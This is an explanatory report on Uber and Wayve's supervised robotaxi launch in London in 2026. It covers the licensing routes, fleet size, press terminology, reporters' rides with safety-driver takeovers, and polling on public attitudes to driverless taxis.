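# How London and Europe Received Uber's First Robotaxi Rides

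## What Uber and Wayve launched in London

On 3 September 2026, the American ride-hailing company Uber began carrying paying passengers in London in cars that largely drive themselves. Wayve, a London company, makes the driving software. A trained, licensed human driver sits behind the wheel on every trip, monitors the software and takes over when needed. Much of the press called the cars robotaxis, the usual word for self-driving taxis, but one of the first disputes was over whether the word fits a car with a human supervisor.

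Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was already running driverless cars in 14 American cities, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), and several Chinese firms were running similar services at home. Europe had moved more slowly. London was the second European city where Uber offered robotaxis of any kind, after Zagreb, according to Sandle's (2026) Reuters report, *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*.

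### Booking a ride

Passengers who request an UberX (the standard service), Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may be offered a Wayve car if one is free nearby, but they cannot order one directly. According to Uber's rider FAQ, *London, your autonomous ride is arriving*, the offer is not available with the larger UberXL, the shared UberX Share or Uber's accounts for teenagers. The passenger has to confirm before the car sets off, or can tap "Find another ride" to get an ordinary Uber instead. Passengers can improve their chances of getting a Wayve car by switching on a preference in the app's settings. More than 140,000 Londoners had done so by launch day, by Uber's (2026) count.

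The fare is the same as for an UberX, Electric or Comfort trip, and the app shows it in advance. The app does not prompt for a tip, Newsday reported, even though there is a person in the driver's seat. Trips run seven days a week and can start and finish anywhere in London except the airports. Before the launch, Uber had said on its website that the service would cover only "select boroughs".

The car is a Ford Mustang Mach-E, an electric SUV, with cameras and radar around the body. It takes up to four passengers, who can sit anywhere but the driver's seat. They unlock the doors with the app and start the trip on a screen inside. The screen greets them by name, works in 64 languages and, according to Wayve (2026), shows the car's planned path. A folding wheelchair fits in the boot, and the driver must help passengers with limited mobility get in and out. Anyone who needs to stay in a wheelchair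 has to book a different Uber product.

The driver spends most of the trip watching, so Uber asks passengers to keep conversation to a minimum. The driver can grab the wheel or touch the brake at any moment and remains legally responsible for the car throughout, even while the software is steering, according to The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). How close drivers keep their hands to the wheel seems to vary. On a press ride two days before the launch, described in The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026), the driver kept his hands in his lap through pedestrian crossings and roadworks. A Bloomberg reporter who rode the same week saw the driver's hands hovering over the wheel.

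### Uber, Wayve and Transport for London

Uber's app usually matches passengers with drivers, who mostly bring their own cars. It has struck deals with several companies for self-driving software rather than making its own. It invested in Wayve in 2024 and again in the February 2026 funding round. Under their partnership, Uber will own and operate the Wayve-powered cars itself, according to an account of that round from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. This is a real departure from Uber's usual business. Uber aimed to have robotaxis in 15 cities worldwide by the end of 2026. The day before the London launch, it announced about 3,300 job cuts, roughly a tenth of its staff, to free money for other spending.

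Wayve has tested on London's streets since 2018. In April 2023 it began a trial of home grocery deliveries with the supermarket chain Asda, with an Asda employee and a Wayve safety driver in each van, according to a Greater London Authority paper. Wayve plans to supply software and leave carmaking to manufacturers such as Nissan, whose electric Leaf is due to carry Wayve's system on Uber in Tokyo. Reports of Wayve's February 2026 funding differ. eWeek's *Uber’s London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push* gave $1.2 billion and The Next Web roughly $1.5 billion, at a valuation near $8.6 billion. The extra capital that Uber promised for later deployments may explain the gap. The September service gave the public its first chance to ride in a car running the Wayve AI Driver, as the company calls its software.

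Transport for London (TfL), the Mayor's transport authority, had a say over the Wayve cars because it licenses the city's taxis and minicabs. A minicab service needs separate TfL licences for the operator, the driver and the vehicle. Uber and Wayve call this the "triple-lock", according to the trade publication TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL*. Uber already had its operator's licence and the safety drivers had theirs, so only the cars still needed licences. TfL has less power over services that run without a driver. The London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (July 2026) explains that the national government issues the permit for those services and TfL can only give or withhold its consent.

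London law divides cars for hire into black cabs and minicabs, and the difference matters in most of the later disputes. A black cab may pick up passengers who hail it in the street. Its driver has passed the Knowledge, an exam that involves memorising the streets across more than 100 square miles of the city. A minicab, legally called a private hire vehicle, may carry only passengers who have booked through a licensed operator, and its driver does not have to take the Knowledge. Uber's London cars and Wayve's are minicabs, so pedestrians cannot hail them. The two trades together have more than 120,000 drivers.

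### Driving without a detailed map

Waymo and Wayve approach driving differently. Before Waymo opens in a city, its cars drive the streets to build a high-definition map, a three-dimensional model that locates lanes, kerbs and traffic lights to within centimetres. A car in service then matches its sensor readings against the map to work out exactly where it is, and it has the street's permanent features in memory before its sensors detect them. The sensors include lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and sits in a dome on the roof of Waymo's cars. The drawback is the work of surveying each new city and keeping the map up to date as the streets change.

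Wayve tries to do without the mapping survey. Its software is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using a very large amount of recorded driving, until the network's output resembles good driving. In a system with hand-coded rules, an engineer must write down in advance who reverses, and when, if two cars meet on a street with room for one. Wayve's network has to learn this from many recorded encounters of the kind. The company calls the approach AV2.0 and reports that its training data come from more than 70 countries and that it has tested in more than 500 cities. It hopes that a network trained this widely can start work in an unfamiliar city without anyone mapping it first. The drawback is that nobody can trace a car's hesitation to a particular line of code.

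The contrast between Wayve and Waymo is easy to exaggerate, because Waymo also trains neural networks and the dispute is mostly about how much a car should rely on a prepared map. Wayve's own claim also varies in strength. Uber said the system works without relying on traditional high-definition maps, while TaxiPoint reported that Wayve does not rely on them "primarily". In June, eWeek reported that Wayve, like Waymo, was mapping London with dozens of cars, which does not fit how Wayve describes its approach. The report may rest on a misunderstanding, since a car gathering training footage looks much like a survey car from the pavement, but the companies have not published enough detail for an outsider to tell.

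London is a fair place to try the idea. Kaity Fischer, a Wayve vice-president, told an audience in June that the city has 20 times as much construction as San Francisco, according to City AM's *Uber and Wayve open waitlist for London robotaxis*. The figure comes from a company's sales pitch, but if it is even roughly right, a detailed map of London would go out of date quickly.

### From the 2025 plan to the September launch

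Uber and Wayve originally planned a more ambitious service than the one they launched. On 10 June 2025 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, brought the start of commercial self-driving pilots forward by more than a year, to spring 2026. EVMagz reported that Uber and Wayve announced the same day that they would take this opportunity to run a fully driverless service in London. They did not give a fleet size or start date. TechRound quoted Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, calling the project "a defining moment for UK autonomy".

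Uber and Wayve carried no robotaxi passengers in London in spring 2026. The national permit scheme that allows driverless trials opened on 15 May, and by early September no company had completed even its first stage for London. By then Uber and Wayve had turned to the older minicab licence, which requires a driver. The change was public by June at the latest, when the companies opened the interest list in the Uber app at the London Tech Week conference. They said that the cars would begin with a trained safety operator and that driverless trips were the long-term ambition.

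TfL then licensed the cars at the start of August, after an inspection against its vehicle standards. Wayve planned to invite selected riders on pilot trips later in the summer and use their comments to prepare for the full launch. The public service opened on 3 September, some months after the spring target and with a person still in the front seat. Kendall would not guess when regulators might allow more. Analysts cited by The Irish Times thought a wider deployment might not come until 2027 or even 2028, and the government does not expect its Automated Vehicles Act, the 2024 law behind the permits, to be fully in effect before the second half of 2027.

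### How many cars there are

Press reports gave three different fleet sizes. The Irish Times and The Next Web reported 15 cars. Reuters and the Associated Press reported fewer than 20, a figure the Associated Press attributed to Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility. A week later, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026), an investigation for The Londoner, reported 12. The companies themselves said only that the fleet was a "small number", and Electrek's *Uber just launched the UK’s first autonomous rides in London* noted the missing figure.

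These numbers probably do not conflict. Fifteen is the maximum that TfL approved. Caroline Russell, who chairs the elected committee that scrutinises London's transport, described the approval as covering "up to 15 vehicles on a trial basis for a year" in the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Maredia's "under 20" is a looser description of the same limit. Twelve is then the number of cars on the app in the first days, and the best figure for how many were available to passengers. Kersley counted 45,000 other licensed drivers on Uber in London, which is 3,750 for every Wayve car, in a city of more than nine million people.

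As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published a trip count or a newer fleet figure. At the start of November, Uber still described its service area as all of London except the airports. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) confirmed on 1 November that every ride still had a licensed driver aboard. Uber has said it will add cars as demand, readiness and regulation allow. But if the August approval stands as Russell described it, the fleet cannot exceed 15 cars before the summer of 2027 unless TfL agrees to more.

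### Waymo and Baidu in London

Waymo is one of two larger rivals preparing to enter the city. *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that Waymo had 24 cars on London's streets by the end of May, all driven by humans. The company had named London and Tokyo as its first cities outside the United States and aimed to open in both during 2026. It was still testing without passengers when Uber's service began. Waymo has signalled that its cars may carry no driver from the first day of service, which would require the national permit. No company had opened a fully driverless passenger service anywhere in Europe by October, when the London Assembly published *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), the transport writer Christian Wolmar, a long-standing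 sceptic, put the number of self-driving cars on test runs around London that month at "a couple of dozen", all with safety drivers. His total looks low, given that Waymo alone had 24 cars there in May.

Baidu, the Chinese technology company, is further behind. Its robotaxi arm, Apollo Go, began road tests in the north-west London borough of Brent on 28 July, with safety staff in the cars. Its partner there is Freenow, a European taxi app owned by Lyft, Uber's American competitor. Baidu supplies the cars, a model called the RT6, and Lyft is to run bookings and daily operations. They showed an RT6 in London on 22 October and hope to carry the public without a driver in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) found no confirmed date. Baidu also has an agreement with Uber. Uber and Lyft both announced in December 2025 that they would try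 Baidu's cars in Britain, and TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) named both as partners in the British tests, so Uber may eventually offer Londoners Baidu's cars alongside Wayve's in its app.

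## Whether a car with a driver aboard is a robotaxi

Uber and Wayve headlined their announcement "First-Ever Autonomous Rides in the UK", but its first sentence called them "supervised autonomous rides". The press first disagreed about whether a headline could honestly leave out the word "supervised".

The London trips are supervised rides, with a safety driver watching the software. In a driverless ride, nobody sits in the driver's seat.

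### The headlines

Herbert (2026) made the strongest claim, telling France 24's audience in *Driverless robotaxis hit the streets of London* that "driverless cabs are now available" in the capital. Anyone who took that literally would expect an empty front seat. CNN's Ziady also used the word in June, writing in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* that driverless cars would soon be open to the public, and The Irish Times used "Driverless robotaxis" in the headline of a report that described a period of safety testing. British law treats the person in the seat as the driver, and most passengers would probably do the same, although one could argue that this person isn't really driving.

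The companies' own word, "autonomous", is harder to fault but easier to misread. Readers will gather that the car drives itself, which is roughly what a passenger sees for most of a trip, but not whether anyone is sitting in front. Electrek repeated "first autonomous rides" in its headline and didn't mention the drivers until the summary underneath.

Three American outlets mentioned the human in their headlines. Axios' *Robotaxis arrive in London* and CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) used almost the same words. Bonk (2026) mentioned the supervisors in brackets in Engadget's *Uber launches first robotaxis in London (with human supervisors)*. Readers of all three learned that the robotaxis had arrived and that humans were aboard, although "still" also suggests that the humans will soon be gone, and nobody had set a date for that.

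Kersley took the opposite view to France 24. He went to the launch party on 3 September, which early invitations had described as a celebration of "autonomous rides in the city for the first time". He found that the party was for a dozen cars with drivers in them, and his article argued that driverless taxis were not coming to London in 2026. That was accurate, but someone who saw only his headline might conclude that nothing had launched.

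Some of the looser wording was wrong in smaller ways. In *You can now order a self-driving taxi in London*, Feilden (2026) told readers of the listings magazine Time Out that they could order a self-driving taxi, but Uber only offers one when it happens to be nearby. A photo caption in the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) called the cars "hailable", although they can legally be hailed only through the app, not at the kerb.

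London politicians had trouble with the terminology. In June, the London Assembly's *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (2026) defined autonomous vehicles as those that can "largely" drive themselves without human input, and said the passenger versions are commonly called "driverless taxis" or "robotaxis". A Wayve car with a safety driver fits that definition and can be called a robotaxi, but it isn't driverless. Two months later, the London Assembly Transport Committee described the Wayve service as starting "without actually operating in fully autonomous mode".

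### Four tests for the word

People who disagree about the label "robotaxi" are often applying different tests. Some ask who steers, some ask who has to keep watching, and some ask who is legally responsible for how the car drives. For many readers, the only test is whether the driver's seat can be empty. The table applies all four tests to a Wayve car on Uber, a Waymo car with nobody in front, and a private Tesla whose software steers and brakes under its owner's supervision. Waymo's driverless cars run in the United States, where liability rules differ, so the Waymo column uses the British pilot rules.

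| Test | Wayve car in London | Waymo car with nobody in front | Private Tesla under supervised driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers? | Software, until the safety driver takes over | Software | Software, until the person at the wheel takes over |
| Who must watch? | The safety driver, throughout | Nobody in the car | The person at the wheel, throughout |
| Who is legally responsible? | The safety driver | The insurer for crashes the car causes; the operator for running it properly | The person at the wheel |
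| Can the seat be empty? | No | Yes | No |

Steering itself can't be enough to make a car self-driving, because the Tesla would then qualify too. The Wayve car gets the same results as the Tesla on the other three tests, which weakens the case for calling the London launch the arrival of robotaxis.

The most popular test is whether the driver's seat is empty, but a car could pass it and still depend on a driver. Britain's code for testing these vehicles lets the responsible human be "in or out of the vehicle", according to the government's guide for councils, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). In principle, then, a company could empty the seat and have someone watch and take over from an office. The better test, and the one Parliament chose, is whether a human *must* watch. Under a 2018 Act, a vehicle is driving itself when it is "not being controlled, and does not need to be monitored,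 by an individual".

The table leaves out some differences between a Wayve car and a Tesla. Wayve's safety driver is trained and licensed by TfL, and their main job is to keep watch. A Tesla owner has bought the system partly to make driving less of a chore. The Wayve car also carries paying passengers, and the companies run it with the aim of eventually removing the driver.

Under section 82 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an "automated passenger service" carries passengers in a vehicle designed to travel autonomously, or in one "being used for a trial with the aim of developing" such vehicles. This part of the Act does not use the word "robotaxi". Uber's London service seems to fit the second half of the definition. But according to the guide for councils, vehicles in such trials are "not 'self-driving'", because a human driver remains responsible for them. So the London service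 can be an automated passenger service that uses no self-driving cars.

"Supervised robotaxi" seems a fair name for what Uber launched. "Robotaxi" alone describes the car the companies hope to have eventually, and "driverless" is false. Part 4 of the same Act will eventually limit what companies may write. It reserves certain terms for officially authorised vehicles and covers marketing likely to confuse people about what a car can do. These rules concern marketing, so they presumably won't affect newspapers.

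### The private hire route

Britain requires no special permit to test self-driving software with a person in charge of the car. Connick (2026) set out the rules in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter to the London Assembly from the government's automated-vehicle unit. A company may test on any public road if it obeys ordinary traffic law and someone with the right driving licence is always "ready, able, and willing to take control". A voluntary code adds training for those people, data recording and a written safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Whether a company followed the code may count for or against it in court after a crash.

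That lets a company drive around London, but to carry passengers it must also meet the ordinary rules for passenger services. For Uber, this meant minicab licences for the operator, the driver and the car. TfL's approval covers only supervised trips with a licensed minicab driver on board, according to New Mobility News' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026). Each car's licence lasts a year, and the requirement for a driver stays in place for that year even if the car makes no mistakes.

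The safety driver is legally the driver. The guide for councils compares the responsibility to that of "anyone else driving a vehicle". If the software takes the car through a red light, the safety driver is responsible, much as if he had pressed the pedal himself, even though he had perhaps a second to overrule it.

In London, the older licences were the faster way to reach the public, although the guide also warns that they "may be difficult and cumbersome" for automated services.

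### The permit route

Uber needs a different legal basis to run a minicab without a driver. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend changes to the law, had concluded that the old categories did not suit driverless vehicles. Connick gave the example of car clubs, which rent out cars, and minicab firms, which supply a car with a driver. The two businesses are hard to tell apart if the car can drive itself to the customer and then on to the destination.

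Part 5 of the 2024 Act replaces those categories with one national permit for automated passenger services, the APS permit. It came into force on 15 May 2026, together with detailed regulations, SI 2026/439. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists the regulations as a "made negative" instrument, which takes effect without a vote unless either House objects. The Lords committee that screens such instruments drew this one to the House's special attention on 19 May.

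Under section 83 of the Act, a car operating within the terms of a permit is not a private hire vehicle "for any purpose", so the minicab rules, including the requirement for a licensed driver, do not apply to it.

Official documents conflict on whether a company can get a permit while it still uses safety drivers. The Next Web described the scheme as allowing trials with or without one, and the wording of the Act and the guide for councils support that. But the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the guide for companies, excludes any vehicle that needs a safety driver while the software is on. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the scheme for the transport secretary, and its online form, *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, is likewise for services "without a safety driver". So Parliament seems to have allowed permits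 for services with safety drivers, but the published application process doesn't offer them. The minicab licence may have been the only practical choice for the service that Uber and Wayve launched.

A driverless service has to get past two agencies. DVSA judges the company and the passenger service, and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves new vehicle models, judges whether the car can drive itself. The guides lay out roughly this order:

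1. The company meets both agencies and Connick's unit before it applies, and describes the car, the software and its commercial plans.
2. The VCA makes a preliminary check on whether the evidence is good enough to go further, and may ask to see the car drive.
3. The VCA audits the company's procedures, assesses its safety case and runs spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The software must handle the whole driving task with nobody controlling or monitoring it, and be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver".
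4. If the car passes, the VCA issues a vehicle special order, which exempts it from rules it cannot meet. The transport secretary then decides whether to list it as capable of driving itself.
5. DVSA examines the company's finances, record, emergency plans and arrangements for disabled passengers. It visits the operations centre and inspects the cars. DVSA can do this while the VCA is still working.
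6. DVSA consults the emergency services and the road authorities most affected, and asks TfL for consent. TfL has six weeks, and if it fails to answer the law counts that as a yes.
7. DVSA decides whether to issue the permit, which names the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions.

The special order in step 4 is needed partly because a 1986 regulation prohibits leaving a motor vehicle unattended. A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat is expected to break that regulation, even when it is carrying passengers.

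Permits can last up to five years, the same maximum as for a minicab operator's licence. The first will run for only about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). The government expects the permit to become effectively compulsory for any self-driving passenger service once the whole Act is in force, leaving the minicab route to cars with drivers.

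### Who answers for the car when the seat is empty

The law would normally hold a driver responsible. When there is no driver, the pilot rules divide that responsibility among other parties. If a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, the 2018 Act makes its insurer liable. An injured cyclist could therefore claim without first working out what in the car's neural network caused the collision.

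The permit holder and its partners must keep the software up to date, maintain the cars and respond when something goes wrong on a trip. They must notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a reportable safety incident, and the government can revoke the special order if they break its conditions. Control-room staff may send the car guidance but may not drive it. Passengers are not responsible for how the car behaves, wherever they sit.

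The full Act is due to divide these duties more clearly from the second half of 2027. An "authorised self-driving entity", probably the software developer or the carmaker, will be responsible for how the car drives. A "no-user-in-charge operator" will handle maintenance and problems on the road, and the permit holder will look after the passengers. One company may hold all three roles or share them. If Uber and Wayve keep their current partnership, Wayve might be responsible for the driving and Uber for the rest, but neither has announced such a split.

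### Is the driver there for legal or technical reasons?

The Next Web wrote that the reason London's first robotaxi has a person in it is "legal rather than technical". It argued that Britain had two routes to a self-driving taxi service, and that Uber and Wayve chose the older one, which requires a driver however good the software is. CBS News said more bluntly that the supervisor is there because London's regulators do not yet allow full autonomy.

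The CBS version needs correcting. Companies had already been able to apply for driverless permits for nearly sixteen weeks when the service opened. A national agency issues the permits, but London's regulator can refuse consent.

The Next Web correctly explains why a car on a minicab licence has a driver, but not why the companies are using that licence. The other route requires a company to satisfy the VCA that nobody needs to watch the car. A company would have had to do what Uber and Wayve did if its software could not yet pass that technical test, or if it could pass but the company had not had time to prove it. The choice of licence doesn't show which of these applies to Wayve.

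There is a good case that time was the obstacle. Two agencies had to finish their assessments, and TfL's six weeks for consent could have taken up more than a third of the period between 15 May and the launch. Waymo makes the same point better. It runs cars with nobody in front in the United States, so its software can plainly do without a driver somewhere, and it had not completed the first stage in London either. Wayve's lack of a permit in September is therefore weak evidence that its software wasn't good enough. (The delays had other causes too, some of them inside TfL.)

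The companies' own statements suggest that the law is not the only reason for having a driver aboard. Uber planned to start with one long before it applied for the minicab licences. When it announced the London plan in June 2025, the French news agency AFP (2025) reported that services would "initially have a human in the driver's seat" who could take over in an emergency. The companies planned this even though they expected a pilot scheme that would permit driverless trips.

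They have since described this as a phased rollout. "We're going to start off small", Uber's Wendy Lee told AFP in Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. The companies told Reuters, in Sandle's report, that fully driverless operations would begin "at some point in the future". Uber's Sarfraz Maredia emphasised the regulators more, telling the Associated Press, in the report Newsday carried, that Uber and Wayve still needed approval to run without a safety driver and that the process was "still playing out".

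Wayve has come closer to giving a technical reason for keeping a driver. According to Asian Voice's *London set for world's first commercial driverless taxi*, the plan in June was for the driver to stay at first while the technology continued to demonstrate its reliability, which is a sensible reason but not a legal one.

The same article quoted Wayve calling its system "ready to go", meaning ready for supervised rides, not for driving alone. *Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer* gives the fuller quotation. Kaity Fischer, the Wayve vice-president, was talking about a launch in the next couple of months, for which the company was "just waiting for a couple last approvals". The plan was always to have a licensed operator behind the wheel at launch, and Wayve was ready for that in September.

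There is little public evidence that Wayve could go further. Asian Voice described a 15-minute demonstration in north London during which the supervisor never had to intervene. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, if something doesn't happen during a period of observation, we can be 95% confident that it happens no more than about three times per period on average. The demonstration therefore rules out only rates above roughly one takeover every five minutes. The true rate is surely far lower, given Wayve's years of testing. A count of takeovers over many thousands of miles of London driving would be much better evidence, but neither company appears to have published one.

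Kersley spent two weeks talking to the companies, researchers and people inside TfL, and he listed "tech hiccups" and "the limits of cutting-edge technology" among the reasons that driverless taxis were late. This suggests that the driver is more than a formality, though it doesn't settle the question for Wayve because he was writing about the whole field.

Most likely, both reasons applied. The licence required a driver, and the companies would have wanted one for the first months anyway. If Wayve's car goes through the VCA's tests, the result will be the first official judgement on whether it still needs a driver.

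## What riders and the public thought

Before the launch, Uber had a list of more than 100,000 Londoners interested in a ride, while polls repeatedly found that most British people would not trust a driverless taxi. Neither finding comes from people who had paid for a trip in a Wayve car. Those passengers should be the best witnesses, but almost nothing from them has been published. Several reporters rode in a Wayve car during launch week and described what happened.

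### The interest list

Uber opened a sign-up list in its app in June. *Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer* described it as for customers who wanted "to be among the first to receive updates". Joining was free but did not reserve a ride. By the time TfL licensed the cars in August, more than 100,000 Londoners had joined, according to AutoTechInsight's *Wayve and Uber advance autonomous ride services in London*.

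Arise TV's *Uber, Wayve Launch London's First Robotaxi Service* (2026) describes the same number as responses to a survey in Uber's London app, from customers who said they would choose a self-driving taxi if one were available. That would be somewhat better evidence, although we still wouldn't know how many customers said no. Most likely the number is the size of the interest list, which Arise TV described loosely.

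By launch day the figure was 140,000. Uber gave it right after mentioning the app's preference setting for Wayve cars, and TaxiPoint's *Uber and Wayve launch first supervised autonomous passenger rides in London* took it as the number of people who had turned that setting on. Turning it on is a stronger sign of interest than joining a mailing list, because the user might then be sent a robotaxi. But Uber's words were "already signed up", which could also describe the June list after a few more weeks of growth.

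The 140,000 people on the list are about 2% of London's roughly seven million adults, and far more than the cars can serve. If each of the 15 approved cars made 20 trips a day (a guess, since Uber publishes no trip counts), it would take more than 15 months to give everyone on the list one ride, longer than TfL's one-year approval. The list alone could therefore keep the cars busy all year, even if nobody else in London wanted to use them.

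The Next Web's *Uber opens a London waitlist for Wayve robotaxis* called the list both a demand signal and a marketing one, which seems right. Wayve's Alex Kendall had predicted in Fortune (2026) that Londoners were "going to love autonomous driving", and the list does show that a good number like the idea, though not what they would use the cars for. *London's robotaxi race has a consumer adoption problem*, from the market-research firm Kadence, called London "a hard place to mistake novelty for need" because the Tube, buses, black cabs, minicabs, cycling and walking already compete for every journey. Uber's list makes that mistake easier because it counts a person who wants to try a robotaxi once the same as a person who would take one to work every day.

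### The reporters' rides

AFP and The New York Times both rode through Westminster on Tuesday 1 September, two days before the public could ride. The New York Times car passed Westminster Abbey, the Houses of Parliament and Big Ben while the steering wheel turned by itself, according to the newspaper's account, which The Irish Times carried. The New York Times also interviewed Kendall in the back seat of one of the cars.

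AFP reported that an operator briefly took back control at an intersection near Big Ben during its ride, but did not explain why. Kaity Fischer of Wayve said, "This is exactly why we start with safety operators behind the wheel."

The Next Web reports that Olivia Solon, the Bloomberg reporter who saw the driver's hands hovering over the wheel, rode on a wet morning the same week. Her remark is more about the driver than about how the car drove, but her trip is at least evidence that the cars run in wet weather.

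The fullest description of how the car drove is second-hand, from Arise TV, which retold the trip of an unnamed reporter it called the first British journalist to ride as a customer. The ride began with a 30-second safety briefing. The car then handled traffic near a demonstration outside Parliament, followed by roadworks, traffic lights and a cyclist who waved it forward at a mini roundabout. On a narrow side road, the back doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded inside and the safety driver took over.

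Wayve said afterwards that the driver had chosen to take over and that it was confident the software would have managed. It published nothing that would let an outsider check this. The claim may be true, since safety drivers are supposed to step in early and some of their takeovers will be unnecessary. A developer can also often replay the recorded scene in simulation to see what the car would have done next. But Wayve's explanations make it hard for any takeover to count against the software, because it presented the one near Big Ben as showing why the driver was there and the one beside the van as a driver being careful.

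At least two of these four rides included a takeover. Four rides are far too few to estimate a rate, and press rides aren't typical trips. The company knows who is in the car and has every reason to send its best drivers. But central Westminster is harder to drive in than most of London, and a reporter is more likely than an ordinary passenger to write down a two-second intervention. The accounts are more useful as examples of what still makes safety drivers take over.

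Uber executive Duvnjak told City AM in June that passengers start by watching the wheel and wondering whether the car has seen the person crossing, then "all of a sudden it becomes magically boring" and they go back to their email. Reporters can't confirm this from a single ride, because their job is to keep watching the car.

### Paying passengers

As of early December 2026, no named member of the public seems to have described a paid Wayve trip in detail in the press. Uber has not published passenger ratings for the cars, or how many passengers turned one down or rode again.

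A dozen cars making only five trips a day each would have completed more than 5,000 trips in the first three months, so a lack of passengers does not explain the silence. Some passengers have presumably posted about their rides online, but those posts would be poor evidence of what riders in general thought, because people are more likely to write about a first ride that thrilled or frightened them than about an ordinary one.

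The refusal rate would be much more informative than sign-ups or polls, because accepting or declining a Wayve car is a real decision by someone who wants to get somewhere. It would have to exclude passengers who had switched on the preference for Wayve cars, since they had already decided. Among the others, a refusal rate of 10% would suggest that most Uber customers don't much mind, and 60% would suggest that the polls describe them well. Uber must have these numbers, because its app records every choice.

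### What the polls found

YouGov ran the most relevant poll for the London Assembly's Transport Committee, which was then holding an inquiry into robotaxis. It questioned 1,053 adult Londoners online between 12 and 19 June 2026 and weighted the answers to represent the city. YouGov asked whether they supported, in principle, the use in London of "self-driving cars operated for a ridesharing company", which it explained were also known as driverless taxis or robotaxis. GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports that 42% were opposed, 29% were in favour, 23% were neither and 6% didn't know. The London Assembly released the results on 15 July under the headline *YouGov survey finds opposition to the introduction of autonomous passenger vehicles* (2026), which is accurate, although opponents were not a majority.

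Londoners were more negative about riding in one. Asked how likely they would be to use such a car if it were available, 29% said likely (7% very likely) and 61% said unlikely (39% very unlikely). Men, people aged 35 to 49, Asian Londoners, private renters and people in inner London were more willing than average.

YouGov also let people choose up to three concerns. Nearly half (48%) picked the car's ability to respond to unexpected situations, 41% picked collisions and 39% technical failure. The absence of a human driver and the newness of the technology were each chosen by 28%, and job losses by 25%. Only 7% chose privacy, even though just 17% of Londoners in the same poll trusted the companies to collect and analyse their personal data. Other concerns apparently worried them more.

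In May, before the launch, Visavadia reported more alarming figures for GB News: almost four in five people in London would not feel comfortable in a driverless vehicle, and only 21% trusted the technology. Both numbers come from a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults by HPI, a company that sells history checks on used cars. They deserve less weight than the Assembly's poll for several reasons.

The HPI survey was more than a year old when GB News used it. HPI's *Motorists' Top Concerns About Driverless Cars* is undated, but Gateway2Lease's *Attitudes towards driverless cars shift into a different gear* discussed the survey in April 2025. HPI also asked about driverless cars in general, and the worries it lists, headed by losing control of the car, are those of a motorist rather than a taxi passenger.

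The "four in five" figure seems to come from subtracting the 21% who trusted the technology from the total. If so, it counts people who weren't sure as uncomfortable. HPI does something similar elsewhere on its page, where it reports that 57% worry about losing control and concludes that the other 43% "have no concerns" about it.

HPI reports that 22% of people across the UK would trust a driverless car, but it names London as the most trusting region, at 21%. A national average can't be higher than the highest regional figure, so the two numbers must come from different questions or different groups of people, or one of them is wrong.

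Most people in national polls are wary, but the share who say they are willing depends heavily on the question. YouGov put several questions to 1,000 adults in Great Britain on 14 October 2025. Two companies that were less established as pollsters or had more to promote found warmer attitudes. The Harris Poll UK's *UK consumers don't fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* introduced the firm's own measure of acceptance, and Covertime's *New research reveals half of UK women would consider a driverless taxi* (2026) was a press release. The table lists the results in order.

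| Question, in short | Positive answers | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| At the same price and convenience, would you pick the driverless taxi over one with a human driver? | 6% | YouGov, 1,000 adults in Great Britain, October 2025 |
| Would you trust a driverless taxi a great deal or a fair amount? | 17% | YouGov, same people |
| Would you trust a driverless car and feel comfortable travelling in it? | 22% | HPI, over 2,000 UK adults, no later than April 2025 |
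| Would you be likely to use one if it were available in London? | 29% | GLA, 1,053 Londoners, June 2026 |
| Would you feel comfortable riding in a driverless taxi, at least in good weather? | 34% | YouGov, same people as above |
| Are you open to using one, now or after seeing others do it? | 39% | Covertime, 1,120 licensed UK drivers, published June 2026 |
| Would you be likely to consider one in a city? | 40% | The Harris Poll UK, 1,000 UK adults |

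YouGov's three rows are the most informative because the same 1,000 people's answers on the same day produced figures of 6%, 17% and 34%. People could cite these figures to argue either that Britain is ready for robotaxis or that it never will be. However, a 59% majority said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances.

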